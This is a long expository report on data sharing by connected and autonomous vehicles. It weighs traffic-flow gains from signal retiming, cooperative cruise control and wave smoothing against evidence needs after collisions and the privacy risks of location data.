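# Data sharing by autonomous vehicles: traffic flow, fault after collisions, and privacy

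## What vehicles record and send, who receives it, and what each use needs

Modern cars continuously record where they are and how they move, and many send part of this data elsewhere. A connected vehicle exchanges data with other vehicles, roadside equipment or remote servers, whether a person or a computer drives it. In an autonomous vehicle, an automated driving system does all the driving, at least under set conditions such as a mapped part of a city. Road managers want data from both kinds of vehicle to reduce delay, and courts, insurers and investigators want it to decide who caused a collision. The same data can reveal where people live, travel and meet.

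One collision can involve all of these interests. Suppose a robotaxi, an autonomous vehicle that carries paying passengers, turns left at a signalled junction and hits an oncoming car, injuring its driver. The road authority wants to know within seconds that a lane is blocked, so it can change the signals upstream. Later it may investigate whether the timing of the traffic signal's turn phase contributed to the collision. The injured driver wants to prove who had the green light, how fast each vehicle was going, and whether software or a human was controlling the robotaxi. The passenger would probably prefer that nobody outside the company learn where the ride began, where it was heading or what the cabin camera recorded.

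### Four streams of data

The safety broadcast is a short signed message that a vehicle with a suitable radio sends to everything nearby, up to ten times a second. It is called a Basic Safety Message in the US and a Cooperative Awareness Message in Europe. It gives the vehicle's position, speed and size. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, it also gives heading and brake status (Federal Register, 2023). At ten messages a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 1.4 metres between messages, so a receiver that saves them all can reconstruct its path almost continuously. *Security analysis & insights into C-ITS standard* (Laskov, 2026), which summarises a talk by the security researcher Q Misell, gives a maximum of 864,000 messages a day. That total assumes ten messages a second for 24 hours, and a car on the road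 for one hour a day sends at most 36,000.

A nearby car needs each message only for the fraction of a second until the next one arrives, but nothing in the signal stops a receiver from keeping it for years. Anyone with a suitable radio within a few hundred metres can pick up the message, and the sender cannot tell who did. Pseudonym certificates partly protect privacy. These are short-lived digital credentials that prove a message comes from an authorised vehicle without naming the vehicle.

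Junctions also transmit data through roadside units, which are radios at junctions or along roads that exchange messages with passing vehicles. Utah DOT (2026), the state's transport department, lists what a unit sends at a connected junction: the current signal phase and its timing, a map of the junction's geometry, and a correction that makes satellite positioning more accurate. None of these messages contains information about individual people. The timing message typically goes out ten times a second, because an outdated countdown to red is useless, and the map goes out about once a second.

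The privacy question arises because the same roadside unit also receives the safety broadcast of every equipped vehicle that passes. The road authority decides whether to store these broadcasts and for how long. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Technology* (2024), a briefing on American pilot projects, warns that large log files on roadside units can hinder the processing of messages.

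Telemetry is the data that a vehicle sends to its manufacturer or fleet operator, usually over the mobile network. It can include location, speed, fault codes, battery condition, hard braking and the use of driver-assistance features. A robotaxi also sends the state of its automated system and, when it needs help from a remote worker, live video. One car may report every few seconds, another at the end of a trip or only when something goes wrong. Each company decides how long to keep the data, within legal limits.

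Demand for telemetry is growing. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of 5GAA, an association of car makers and telecoms companies, describes companies that want real-time data on vehicle health and driver behaviour in their fleets. It also cites a Dutch road-monitoring programme with Mercedes-Benz as an example of what road operators could do with data from cars. Unlike the safety broadcast, telemetry arrives under a fixed identity. The vehicle identifiers that 5GAA lists include the subscriber and device numbers of the mobile connection, which stay the same from trip to trip. The company that receives the data usually knows who bought the car or booked the ride.

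Other records stay on board until someone fetches them. An event data recorder continuously overwrites its data until a crash triggers it to save the few seconds around the event. A driving-mode record logs, with timestamps, whether the human or the automated system was driving and any requests to take over. An automated driving system's sensor log holds the camera, lidar (laser ranging), radar and software records of a drive. Sensor logs grow too fast for operators to keep everything, so they choose what to keep by their own rules. The vehicle's owner, a police investigator or the manufacturer may be able to read these records, given the right tools and legal authority.

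After the collision in the example, the evidence is scattered. The road authority holds the traffic signal's history. The injured driver's own car may hold a few seconds of speed and braking data. Safety broadcasts from either vehicle survive only if a receiver saved them. The robotaxi's operator, which is also the most likely defendant, holds the robotaxi's sensor log, by far the most detailed record.

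### Precision, time, speed and identity

The table shows which properties of the data matter most for each of the three aims. The first two columns show what a use needs, and the third shows what does harm.

| Property | Traffic flow | Fault after a collision | Privacy: what does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | The correct lane for signal control; tens of metres for travel times | The correct lane or better, with times to a fraction of a second | Street-level position can already point to a home or a clinic; finer data picks out the building |
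| Time span | Seconds to minutes for live control; weeks of totals for new signal plans | Seconds around the impact; minutes where a handover between human and system is in dispute | Repeated trips expose home, work and routine, though one sensitive trip can be enough |
| Speed of delivery | About a second at the signal; minutes for route advice; days for new signal plans | No urgency, provided someone preserves the record unaltered | Live data lets someone follow a person; old data still reveals their history |
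| Link to an identified vehicle | Unnecessary for most purposes; buses and ambulances that request a green light must prove their status | Essential | Turns a trace of movement into a record about a person; a long trace can do this without a name |

Lane-level precision, which the U.S. Department of Transportation defines as an error of less than 1.5 metres, is hard to achieve. The department notes that tall buildings degrade satellite positioning in the dense streets where junctions are busiest. Its solution is to combine satellite fixes with the car's own speed data and signals from roadside units.

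Signal control and fault-finding require different data. A signal controller works better with data from many vehicles, each tracked for about a minute, and does not need to know whose they are. An inquiry into fault requires data from two or three identified vehicles, but that data can arrive months later. Neither use ordinarily requires a record of an identified vehicle's movements over many weeks, which is the most harmful combination in the table. The data can therefore be limited considerably without losing either use.

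There is a limit to how far the data can be reduced. To measure delay, a road authority has to know that the car now at the stop line is the one that joined the queue forty seconds ago. This requires linking, which means working out that two records belong to the same vehicle, even if only over a few hundred metres. After a collision with a robotaxi, a lawyer for the injured driver may want months of records from the fleet's earlier drives, to argue that its software had made the same mistake before.

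The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Saving Lives with Connectivity* (2024), a national deployment plan without legal force, says agencies should collect the minimum personal information necessary for a purpose, keep it for the shortest practical time and use it for nothing else.

### How far robotaxis use V2X

Engineers call the radio messages vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication. It includes vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) messages, such as safety broadcasts, and vehicle-to-infrastructure (V2I) messages, such as signal timings. Direct V2X messages go straight from one radio to another, while network V2X messages pass through the mobile phone system. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, network V2X suits information sent over longer distances, and direct V2X suits warnings that must arrive almost at once.

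Direct V2X is radio communication between a vehicle and other vehicles or traffic signals. A car can have it and still depend entirely on its human driver. Every commercial robotaxi is a connected vehicle in the broad sense, because it stays in contact with its operator's servers, but an autonomous vehicle can drive without direct V2X. Waymo's robotaxis in the US, for instance, use their own cameras, lidar and radar together with a stored map, and they recognize traffic lights with their cameras. Few other vehicles transmit V2X messages that the robotaxis could use.

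The radio seems to play a larger part in China. After a visit to Shanghai in 2025, 5GAA wrote that the safe operation of robotaxis there depends on several mobile subscriptions per vehicle, highly available connections and "C-V2X-enabled perception extension", meaning outside data about things the vehicle's own sensors cannot detect. 5GAA exists to promote C-V2X, and it doesn't say how many robotaxis use it. Its statement is good evidence that some Chinese operators want the extra data, but weaker evidence that their vehicles need it to drive safely.

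NHTSA points out in the Federal Register that V2V signals travel around corners and through bad weather, where cameras and other sensors may fail. In Paris in May 2025, the supplier Valeo and its partner Marben had two cars share sensor data so that one could warn the other of a pedestrian crossing at a junction with an obstructed view. 5GAA presents this as the first such demonstration of 5G direct V2X on the road, which suggests the technology is at an early stage. The association also says that its members are concentrating for now on warnings to human drivers. For robotaxis, telemetry and sensor logs are therefore the most important data streams at present, for both fault and privacy.

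### A failed mandate and a change of radio

Radio policy is a major reason for the shortage of equipped cars in the US. In 1999 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the airwaves, reserved 75 megahertz of spectrum near 5.9 GHz for intelligent transport. The technology at the time was dedicated short-range communications (DSRC), a relative of Wi-Fi. On 12 January 2017 NHTSA proposed requiring DSRC-based V2V radios in all new light vehicles. The U.S. Department of Transportation cites NHTSA's estimate that just two applications could prevent 439,000 to 615,000 crashes a year when fully in use. One warns drivers about crossing traffic, and the other covers left turns, as in the robotaxi's collision.

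The proposal drew 492 comments. Most of the organisations that commented supported a mandate. Most of the more than 350 private citizens were worried about cybersecurity, privacy or sensitivity to electromagnetic fields, but the official reasons for what happened next did not include privacy.

In November 2020 the FCC gave the lower 45 megahertz of the band to unlicensed devices such as Wi-Fi routers. It kept the top 30, from 5.895 to 5.925 GHz, for transport and required users to move to a newer system, cellular V2X (C-V2X). The FCC's *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024) repeats the reasons: the services planned for DSRC had not appeared in twenty years, other technologies could provide many of the safety features, and faster Wi-Fi would bring large public benefits. Transport groups challenged the decision in a federal appeals court and lost.

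All the technical requirements in NHTSA's draft rule now depended on a radio technology that was being phased out. The agency withdrew the proposal on 20 November 2023, explaining in the Federal Register that it would need significant new analysis before deciding whether any V2V standard was appropriate.

Despite its name, C-V2X can send messages directly between radios without a phone mast. But DSRC and C-V2X radios cannot communicate with each other, so the switch from DSRC to C-V2X forces owners to replace or convert their equipment. The FCC's *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau and Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Provide Guidance* (2025) sets the end of DSRC operation at 14 December 2026, when the regulator will delete any remaining DSRC roadside units from its licences. Few people will notice, since the notice describes two decades of DSRC deployment as "extremely sparse"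 and counts 124 active licensees, some of which probably never registered a unit in the lower part of the band.

### Equipped vehicles and junctions in December 2026

The US has no settled national total. In 2026 the federal government released only an initial prototype of a deployment map, according to *Georgia Event Showcases New Multimodal Trip Planning Tool*, a newsletter from its intelligent transport office, ITS JPO. Georgia has fitted connected-vehicle technology at more than 1,200 signalised junctions and has over 700 further sites ready for C-V2X, METRO Magazine reports. Any of those junctions still on DSRC must convert by 14 December. ITS America's *Saving Lives with Connectivity* reports that Maricopa County in Arizona, one of three federal model sites, is equipping 750 junctions but only about 400 vehicles, including emergency vehicles, trucks and buses.

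That imbalance reflects who pays for the equipment. Public agencies can choose to buy roadside units, which cost $900 to $5,250 each before installation, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation, but a private car gets a radio only if its manufacturer sees a reason to fit one. The 2024 national plan aimed to have V2X at a quarter of signalised junctions in the 75 largest metropolitan areas by 2028. Its target for manufacturers was that just two would have suitable cars in production, or promise them, by the same year. According to 5GAA, the plan has been on hold since the change of administration in 2025.

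Europe already has cars with radios on the road, including the Volkswagen Golf, which has had a Wi-Fi-based one since 2019, but it has not agreed on a successor to that technology. 5GAA gives no total for equipped vehicles or junctions in Europe. It describes continuing uncertainty over the 5.9 GHz band and is studying whether the older and newer systems could share it on neighbouring channels. In India, by contrast, a draft rule of August 2026 would require V2V equipment in all new vehicles, including two-wheelers, from 1 October 2028, according to Autocar India's *MoRTH proposes mandatory V2V communication systems from October 2028* (2026).

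China publishes the firmest figures on C-V2X deployment. *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X*, by the journalist 范 (2026), reports that the country had installed more than 11,000 roadside units by early 2026, and that 20 pilot cities had built the roadside sensors and cloud platforms to go with them. Manufacturers delivered 344,000 passenger cars with factory-fitted C-V2X in the first half of 2026, or 4.03% of the market. An executive at a C-V2X supplier told 范 that some car makers think C-V2X does less to sell cars than a large screen does. A draft national standard from July 2026 would make the equipment compulsory in new commercial buses and trucks 25 months after the standard takes effect, and an unnamed industry source says that work on a wider mandate has begun.

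Even 4% is very little for V2V, because both cars need a radio for one to warn the other. If equipped cars were spread at random among those new Chinese cars, only about one meeting in 600 would involve two of them, and the share would be even lower among all cars on the road. A roadside unit can get some information from a single equipped car, but how much it gets depends on the penetration rate, the share of vehicles on a road that send usable data.

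## How shared data improves traffic flow

Engineers can improve traffic signals with data from a small share of vehicles, but closer spacing on a motorway requires most cars to have radios. Coordinated routing and speed advice that damps stop-and-go waves require a share somewhere between the two. A city can therefore have some benefits now, while others depend on many years of sales of equipped cars.

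### Signal timing from vehicle trajectories

Many traffic signals follow a fixed plan with three main settings. The cycle length is the time a signal takes to go through all its phases, the split is each direction's share of green time, and the offset is the lag between the start of green at one junction and at the next. With a good offset, cars that leave one junction on green reach the next one on green. Engineers usually choose these settings from manual traffic counts. Counting is expensive, so fixed-plan junctions in the US typically get new settings only every three to five years.

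*Traffic light optimization with low penetration rate vehicle trajectory data* (Wang, Jerome and colleagues, 2024) uses telemetry from General Motors cars instead of traffic counts. Its only traffic input is each car's trajectory, a series of positions and times. From this, software works out where the car stopped and how long it was delayed, measured from when it would have reached the junction if nothing had slowed it to when it left. The stopping place also gives information about cars that send no data. *Improving traffic signal timing with a handful of connected vehicles* (University of Michigan, 2024) gives the example of a car that stops about 100 feet (30 metres) before the junction, almost certainly because at least three or four others are ahead of it.

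Engineers can study queues at a traffic signal even when few cars send data, by combining many signal cycles. Suppose 6% of cars send data and 15 cars arrive in each cycle. The chance that at least one of the 15 sends data is 1 − 0.94^15, or about 60%, so about four cycles in ten provide no data. But a fixed signal repeats the same cycle for hours, and traffic is similar from one weekday to the next, so Wang and colleagues overlaid all the trajectories from the same time of day as if they belonged to a single cycle. With a 90-second cycle, the hours from 10:00 to 15:00 on 15 weekdays contain 3,000 cycles. At an average of 0.9 visible cars per cycle, that makes about 2,700 trajectories, enough to show how the queue usually grows and clears.

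The pooled data still does not show how many cars went unseen. To estimate this, the researchers assume a penetration rate (the share of cars that report data), scale up the observed arrivals to match, and calculate the average delay that much traffic would cause. The lower the assumed rate, the more unseen cars it implies and the longer the calculated delay. They choose the rate at which the calculated delay equals the delay in the data. They then use the same model to predict delays and stops under other signal settings, and engineers load the best plan into the controllers. The method assumes that the reporting cars are a random sample of the traffic, so the estimate could be wrong on a road full of delivery vans that don't report.

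Pooled data cannot show current conditions at a junction, which a signal needs to adapt in real time. Max-pressure control, one real-time method, gives green to the traffic whose queue most exceeds the queue on the road it would enter. Most real-time methods that rely on connected cars need about 25% of cars to be connected, according to USDOT's *Simulation of Connected Vehicle Trajectory-based Adaptive Control Algorithm in Michigan* (2024). At that rate, a signal with 15 cars per cycle would receive data from nearly four of them on average, and from at least one in about 99% of cycles.

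### Cooperative following at short gaps

The capacity of a motorway lane depends on how closely cars follow one another. If the fronts of successive cars pass a fixed point h seconds apart on average, the lane carries 3600/h vehicles an hour. An average gap of 1.8 seconds gives 2,000 vehicles an hour, and 0.9 seconds gives 4,000.

Ordinary adaptive cruise control uses radar or a camera to keep a car's distance from the one ahead. Cooperative adaptive cruise control adds vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) messages from the car ahead, which include its acceleration. The following car's computer uses these messages to calculate how hard to brake or accelerate, and it can respond almost as soon as the leader does. Radar can detect braking only after the leader has measurably slowed, so a car that relies on it needs a larger gap.

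As with V2V warnings, both cars need a radio. Behind a car without one, the system loses its advantage, as *Influence of CAV Clustering Strategies on Mixed Traffic Flow Characteristics* (2020) explains. If a share p of cars is connected and these mix at random with the rest, both cars are connected in a share p² of leader-follower pairs. With gaps of 0.9 seconds for those pairs and 1.8 seconds for all others, the mean gap is:

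h = 0.9p² + 1.8(1 − p²) = 1.8 − 0.9p²

| Connected cars (p) | Pairs with a short gap (p²) | Mean gap | Vehicles an hour | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.80 s | 2,000 | – |
| 20% | 4% | 1.76 s | 2,041 | 2% |
| 50% | 25% | 1.58 s | 2,286 | 14% |
| 80% | 64% | 1.22 s | 2,941 | 47% |
| 100% | 100% | 0.90 s | 4,000 | 100% |

If 4% of cars on the road had radios, roughly the share among new Chinese cars in early 2026, capacity would rise by less than 0.1%. The gain is larger when connected cars travel together. If 20% of cars were connected and they all drove in one long line, nearly a fifth of pairs of consecutive cars could use the short gap, and capacity would rise by about 11%. But forming that line takes extra lane changes, which disturb traffic.

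### Speed advice that damps stop-and-go waves

Dense motorway traffic sometimes stops for no visible reason. One driver brakes slightly, the next brakes a little harder, and further back cars come to a halt. This stop-and-go wave travels backwards through the traffic. A car can absorb the wave by slowing down early to open a gap ahead, then closing the gap at a steady speed while the cars in front stop and start. The drivers behind it don't have to stop either.

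In November 2022 researchers tried this with 100 cars in the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes how most of the cars worked. A central server received average speeds from the traffic data company INRIX for stretches of road 500 to 800 metres long. These speeds combined all lanes and were about three minutes old. The server used them to calculate a target speed for each stretch. Each car downloaded the targets, and its onboard neural network combined them with the car's own recent speeds to adjust the maximum speed and following gap of its cruise control. The cars exchanged no messages with each other.

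A traffic wave that moves backwards at 20 km/h covers a kilometre in three minutes, so the server had to predict where it had gone.

Road authorities can also send speed advice as a temporary speed limit, on signs or by V2X. *Coordinated Lane-Level Variable Speed Limits and Ramp Metering for Successive Weaving Segments* (2026) models automated cars as always obeying such limits and human drivers as obeying only partly. Perfect obedience is plausible for a computer, but the benefit then depends on whether a computer or a person is driving, as well as on who receives the message.

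### Coordinated routing

Navigation apps collect travel times from phones and cars, then offer each driver the quickest route. This can still make trips longer than necessary. Suppose 1,000 cars an hour can choose between a bypass that always takes 20 minutes and a road through town that takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars an hour using it. Drivers keep choosing the town road while it is quicker, until all 1,000 use it and it takes 20 minutes too.

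To minimize total travel time, a coordinator would send 500 cars down each road. The town road would then take 15 minutes and the bypass 20, for an average of 17.5. No one's trip would take longer than before, but each driver on the bypass could save almost five minutes by switching back. An app cannot make human drivers take the slower route. A robotaxi company could assign routes to its whole fleet, but it has little reason to delay its own passengers so that other people arrive sooner.

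To calculate the split, the coordinator needs the traffic volume and travel time on each road, and an estimate of how many people are going where. To assign a route to each vehicle, it also needs that vehicle's destination. Coordinated routing is probably the least tested of the four mechanisms on real roads, because it requires rival apps and fleets to follow the same plan.

### Results on real roads

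Wang and colleagues tested their signal method in Birmingham, Michigan, which has 34 signalised junctions, most of them without detectors. More than three-quarters of the junctions had not been retimed in over two years. The software showed that timings could be improved at two isolated junctions and on two of the city's three main corridors. Engineers installed the new plans in late March 2022, changing only the offsets on the corridors. The researchers then compared three weeks of weekday data from before the change with three weeks from after.

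| Road and period | Delay per car at each junction | Stops per car at each junction |
|---|---|---|
| Adams Road, morning peak | 13.9 s to 10.9 s (−22%) | 0.46 to 0.33 (−29%) |
| Adams Road, all periods | 13.9 s to 12.2 s (−12%) | 0.44 to 0.36 (−19%) |
| Old Woodward Avenue, morning peak | 19.0 s to 16.1 s (−16%) | 0.44 to 0.42 (−6%) |
| Old Woodward Avenue, all periods | 18.3 s to 17.6 s (−4%) | 0.49 to 0.44 (−11%) |

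The study's main reported gains, cuts of up to 20% in delay and 30% in stops, are close to the results for the best period on the better road. Drivers who passed all six signals on Adams Road saved about ten seconds on average. These are useful gains for a change that needed no new equipment, but the study compared the same roads in different months, so a seasonal change in traffic could explain part of them. The researchers also left out the side streets, reasoning that the new signal offsets would not affect them.

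A follow-up in nearby Pontiac casts some doubt on that reasoning. Jerome, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Signal Retiming for Large Scale Networks with Vehicle Trajectory Data*, retimed seven signals on Telegraph Road with data from about 7% of vehicles. At Huron Street, a new offset and a longer green cut the delay for westbound cross traffic by almost 40 seconds, partly because cars from the previous signal on Huron Street now arrived on green. A different offset could have had the opposite effect.

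Pontiac is a stronger test than Birmingham because a consultant had recently retimed the same road using traffic counts. Across all movements, including side streets, the consultant's plan had cut delay by 13.7% and stops by 14.9%. The first trajectory-based plan cut them by 17.4% and 20.4%, measured against the same period in October 2023. After a second round of adjustments in July 2025, the cuts were 16.3% and 18.6%. On Telegraph Road itself, this final plan cut delay by 11.9%, slightly less than the consultant's 14.5%.

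The final figures come from about a week of summer data, because roadworks had disrupted traffic just before, and were collected almost two years after the baseline. The safest conclusion is that a 7% sample can do about as well as a conventional study. It may also cost less, as Jerome and colleagues estimate $2,754 per junction, compared with $4,210 for the conventional method. According to the project's page, *OSaaS*, General Motors has licensed the technology, and development will continue with federal grants.

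Boston has tried the idea on a much larger scale, using anonymised movement data from phones. Google's Project Green Light infers current signal timings from this data and recommends small changes, which city engineers accept or reject. *Project Green Light’s work to reduce urban emissions using AI* refers to a potential cut in stops of up to 30%. The City of Boston announced early on that stop-and-go traffic had fallen by over 50% at two junctions.

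The later results are more modest. Jascha Franklin-Hodge, Boston's former chief of streets, reports in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light* that the city has applied recommendations at more than a quarter of its 900 signalised junctions since 2024, and that delay at the modified junctions has fallen by 13% on average. Engineers reversed the changes at about a third of locations because traffic did not improve or got worse. Some of the successes came from finding broken detectors or wrongly configured signals, which a good inspection would also have found.

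Franklin-Hodge adds that a change that helps one junction can push the queue to another with less room for it. A longer signal cycle near a railway station might reduce delay for cars but make a much larger number of pedestrians wait. Vehicle data does not include those pedestrians, so a program that minimises vehicle delay will tend to recommend the longer cycle.

The remaining road trials use V2X radios. In Alpharetta, Georgia, signals detected approaching school buses and extended the green for them. The U.S. Department of Transportation reports that the buses made 40% fewer stops, took 13% less time and travelled 18% faster. Diesel buses also used 12.4% less fuel. Priority can work with a single equipped vehicle, because the signal needs to detect only that vehicle, but extending its green lengthens the red for other traffic by the same amount.

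The department also credits the connected-vehicle pilot in Tampa, Florida, with cutting travel time by 30% and forward-collision conflicts by 9%. The applications it names warn drivers when they are likely to hit the car ahead and when they need to slow down at the end of a ramp. The department's briefing doesn't explain how such warnings would cut travel time that much, so the 30% figure is weak evidence for what V2X would do elsewhere.

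The clearest field measurement of an effect on stop-and-go waves comes from one of the 100 cars near Nashville, which ran a different controller from the rest. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, used roadside cameras to track the traffic around it. Over the 1.4 km behind the car, the variance in speed was half that in front. The effect was strongest within 200 to 400 metres, and oscillations began to return at around 600 metres. The test covered only one car on one morning, and steadier traffic is not necessarily faster.

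### Results in simulation

In a simulated corridor in Houston, vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) and vehicle-to-infrastructure (V2I) messages helped coordinate cars and signals. The U.S. Department of Transportation reports that delay from stops fell by 50% as more vehicles gained the technology. That is several times the improvement in Birmingham or Pontiac, but the simulation assumes a fleet of equipped vehicles that does not exist yet.

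Simulations of real-time signal control give smaller gains. The Michigan simulation that USDOT summarises was designed to work with few connected cars, and it cut total delay by up to 16.3% compared with signals that respond to ordinary detectors. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (2026) describes simulations in which coordinated signals made traffic along a main road faster and smoother, but stronger coordination generally worsened traffic in conflicting directions.

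Simulation results for cooperative following roughly agree with the formula. *Clustering Strategies of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (2019) cites one simulation with a capacity of 3,600 vehicles an hour per lane when 90% of cars have the system, and another with 4,250 when all do. The formula gives 3,361 and 4,000. In a third simulation, of a four-lane highway, the advantage appeared only when more than 40% of cars had the system.

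Both capacity figures come from models of a single lane, where nobody overtakes or cuts in. *Traffic Flow Characteristics and Lane Use Strategies for Connected and Automated Vehicle* (2019) points out that field tests tend to involve only a handful of cars. Such tests can show that a 0.9-second gap is possible, but not whether the capacity figures hold on a motorway used by thousands of cars.

Jang and colleagues also simulated a single lane. In a bottleneck, the part of their controller that handles speeds below 60 mph raised throughput by up to 14.7% and fuel economy by up to 8.2%. With a passing traffic wave, it raised fuel economy by up to 23% but throughput by less than 3%, and average speed fell by about 2%.

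Other drivers limit how much a car can smooth real traffic. Absorbing a stop-and-go wave completely can take a gap of up to 320 metres, according to *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2026), but in earlier field experiments other drivers moved into such gaps or followed the slow car too closely. Ji and colleagues used nine weeks of rush-hour speeds from Interstate 24 to calculate how much fuel smoother driving would save if the gap never exceeded 160 metres. In the calculation, carbon dioxide emissions from passenger cars fell by 10% to 14%, depending on the lane, and the potential reduction for trucks was about twice as large. The calculation holds every journey time constant, so it provides no evidence that smoothing shortens delays. The savings are also an upper limit for that gap, because the calculation assumes that the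 driver knows in advance what the traffic ahead will do.

### How much on-board sensors can do alone

Sharing data may add fairly little to the control of stop-and-go waves, since a car near Nashville smoothed traffic with ordinary cruise-control sensors. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, showed that one automated car could calm the waves that 21 human drivers created on a circular track. Hayat and colleagues gave their controller a local mode, which estimates a steady speed from the movements of the car directly ahead and needs no outside data. Their car could also use targets from the central server when available.

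Data from outside the car is more clearly useful when the wave is still out of sight. In a simulation in *Numerical Investigation of Traffic State Reconstruction and Control Using Connected Automated Vehicles* (2020), a controller with full information about the road eliminated close to 80% of delay. With reports only from connected cars about half a kilometre apart, it still eliminated around 72%. In another run, four connected cars reached a wave first but sent no data. The controller underestimated the size of the wave, and the car it was directing failed to clear it completely. Reports from a few cars can therefore largely replace complete knowledge of the road, but a car without any reports will often slow down too late or too little.

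On-board sensors are a poorer substitute for shared data in cooperative following. The cruise control in the Nashville cars offered gaps of about 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds, and *Clustering Strategies of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* cites research in which ordinary adaptive cruise control slightly reduced road capacity. Better sensors and faster computers might allow shorter gaps without a radio, especially in autonomous vehicles, but they still could not detect the lead vehicle's decision to brake until its speed or brake lights changed.

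The objection fails almost entirely for traffic signals. A robotaxi's cameras can recognise a red light, but the signal plan won't change unless someone sends data to the road authority. The realistic alternative to sharing is roadside equipment, which counts every vehicle and needs no data from car makers. Jerome and colleagues estimate that detectors and related equipment for continuous monitoring cost around $50,000 to install and $2,000 a year to maintain. A city can reasonably pay that at its busiest junctions, but is unlikely to do so at all of them.

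### Faster roads and additional traffic

If a road becomes faster, some people will drive more, travel at busier times or switch from the bus. Traffic engineers call the extra trips induced traffic. These trips benefit the people who make them, but they use up part of the time saved and add emissions. None of the field trials ran long enough, or over a wide enough area, to measure this.

*A Performative Control Approach to Day-to-Day Traffic Signal Retiming* (2026) simulates Denver traffic, with demand responding to the signals from one day to the next. At the initial level of demand, retiming the signals once with a standard formula cut the average wait from 249 to 229 seconds. Under a much heavier load, with about 50% more vehicles getting through each hour, the average wait with the new plan was 291 seconds, shorter than the 340 seconds under the old plan but longer than the original 249.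 Nobody expects a signal plan to attract that much traffic, but this stress test shows that enough new traffic can outweigh the benefit of a good retiming.

The risk of extra traffic probably grows with the time saved. Saving ten seconds on Adams Road will persuade very few people to make an extra trip. A 47% increase in motorway capacity is similar to adding almost two lanes to a four-lane carriageway, and planners should expect drivers to respond similarly. Autonomous vehicles could add more traffic, since they can travel empty and their passengers can do other things on the way. Wave smoothing carries less risk because it mainly saves fuel. To keep the time savings from higher capacity, a city would also have to limit demand, for instance with a congestion charge.

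### Live data about individual vehicles, or totals

The uses differ in how recent the data must be and whether it has to describe individual vehicles.

| Use | Data it needs | How recent | Are totals enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retiming fixed signals | Arrivals, stops and delays at each junction | Weeks old | Yes, once someone has calculated them from individual trajectories |
| Real-time signal control | Queues and approaching vehicles | Seconds | Partly; with few connected cars, each trajectory matters |
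| Bus priority | Position and status of one bus | Seconds | No |
| Cooperative following | Speed, position and acceleration of the car ahead | Tenths of a second | No |
| Speed advice | Average speed on each stretch of road | Minutes | Yes |
| Coordinated routing | Travel times, volumes and numbers of trips between areas | Minutes | Yes, unless a coordinator assigns each vehicle's route |

Cooperative following has the strictest requirements, but it needs no central database and no information about who is in the car ahead or where they are going. Retiming a traffic signal doesn't require live data, but someone must first collect thousands of trajectories. The Pontiac data had a record about every three seconds, giving the time, the speed, an anonymised trip number and a position accurate to 3 to 5 metres.

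The road authority may not need to receive those records. The Birmingham model uses the average delay and the distribution of arrivals and departures within a cycle, so a car maker could calculate these and send only the results. Some aggregate figures are also easier to obtain than others. The simulations in *Cooperative Vehicular Traffic Monitoring in Realistic Low Penetration Scenarios* produced good traffic estimates with about 10% of vehicles taking part. Estimates of average speed hardly depended on this share, while estimates of vehicle numbers and density were usable only when the share was predictable.

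Routing can work with totals too. In the bypass example, the coordinator could publish advice that half of all cars should take each road, and each car's computer could then pick one at random without revealing its destination. Companies may prefer such arrangements for commercial reasons. Wang, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Fostering Data Collaboration in Digital Transportation Marketplaces*, mention private bus operators in Hong Kong that refused to give the government their operational data. The paper's own calculations suggest that more fleets would share data voluntarily if cities accepted less precise data.

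## How recorded data shows who was at fault in a collision

After a collision, investigators have to establish what happened and who or what was driving, and a court or insurer then decides who is legally responsible. Investigators can often answer the factual questions from recorded data, sometimes to within a metre or two, but legal responsibility also depends on local law. Proof that a robotaxi's software was driving does not show that it drove badly, or that any bad driving caused the collision.

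### Negligence, product defects and strict liability

Negligence is harming someone by failing to take reasonable care. The injured person has to show that a careful driver would have acted differently and that this would have prevented or reduced the harm. The important facts are usually how fast each vehicle was going, what its driver could see and when the driver reacted, all within a few seconds. Many courts can divide fault, so a driver who ran a red light may still recover part of the damages from someone who had time to brake and didn't.

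In a product defect claim, the injured person argues that the vehicle or its software was less safe than it should have been. In the United States, the claimant often has to show that a safer design was feasible. Under EU law, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Either way, the claim depends on which software version was running, what it detected, and how it behaved in tests and in similar situations.

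Under strict liability, a claimant does not have to prove carelessness, but what they do have to prove varies. To hold a manufacturer strictly liable, the claimant must prove that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the injury. In Germany, the keeper of a vehicle is generally liable for injuries that its operation causes, even if the vehicle has no defect. In Great Britain, if an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. For a British claimant, proof that the system was driving may therefore matter more than any detail of its software.

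### Event data recorders

Event data recorders, which save a few seconds of data around a crash, are the most widespread source of evidence. The US rules, Part 563, don't require a recorder but set a common format for light vehicles that have one. NHTSA's 2024 rule, *Event Data Recorders*, estimates that 99.5% of light vehicles from model year 2021 had a recorder that met the requirements. These recorders must save the vehicle's speed, accelerator or throttle position, and whether the brake was on before the crash. If they also save steering, engine speed, or anti-lock brake or stability control activity, that data must follow the same timing rules as the required data.

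Part 563 originally required two readings a second for the last five seconds, or 11 readings including the one at the moment of the crash. The 2024 rule increases this to ten readings a second for 20 seconds, or 201 in total. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), the longer record covers the last 300 metres instead of the last 75. The higher rate is also more likely to record a brief press of the brake, which could fall between two readings half a second apart.

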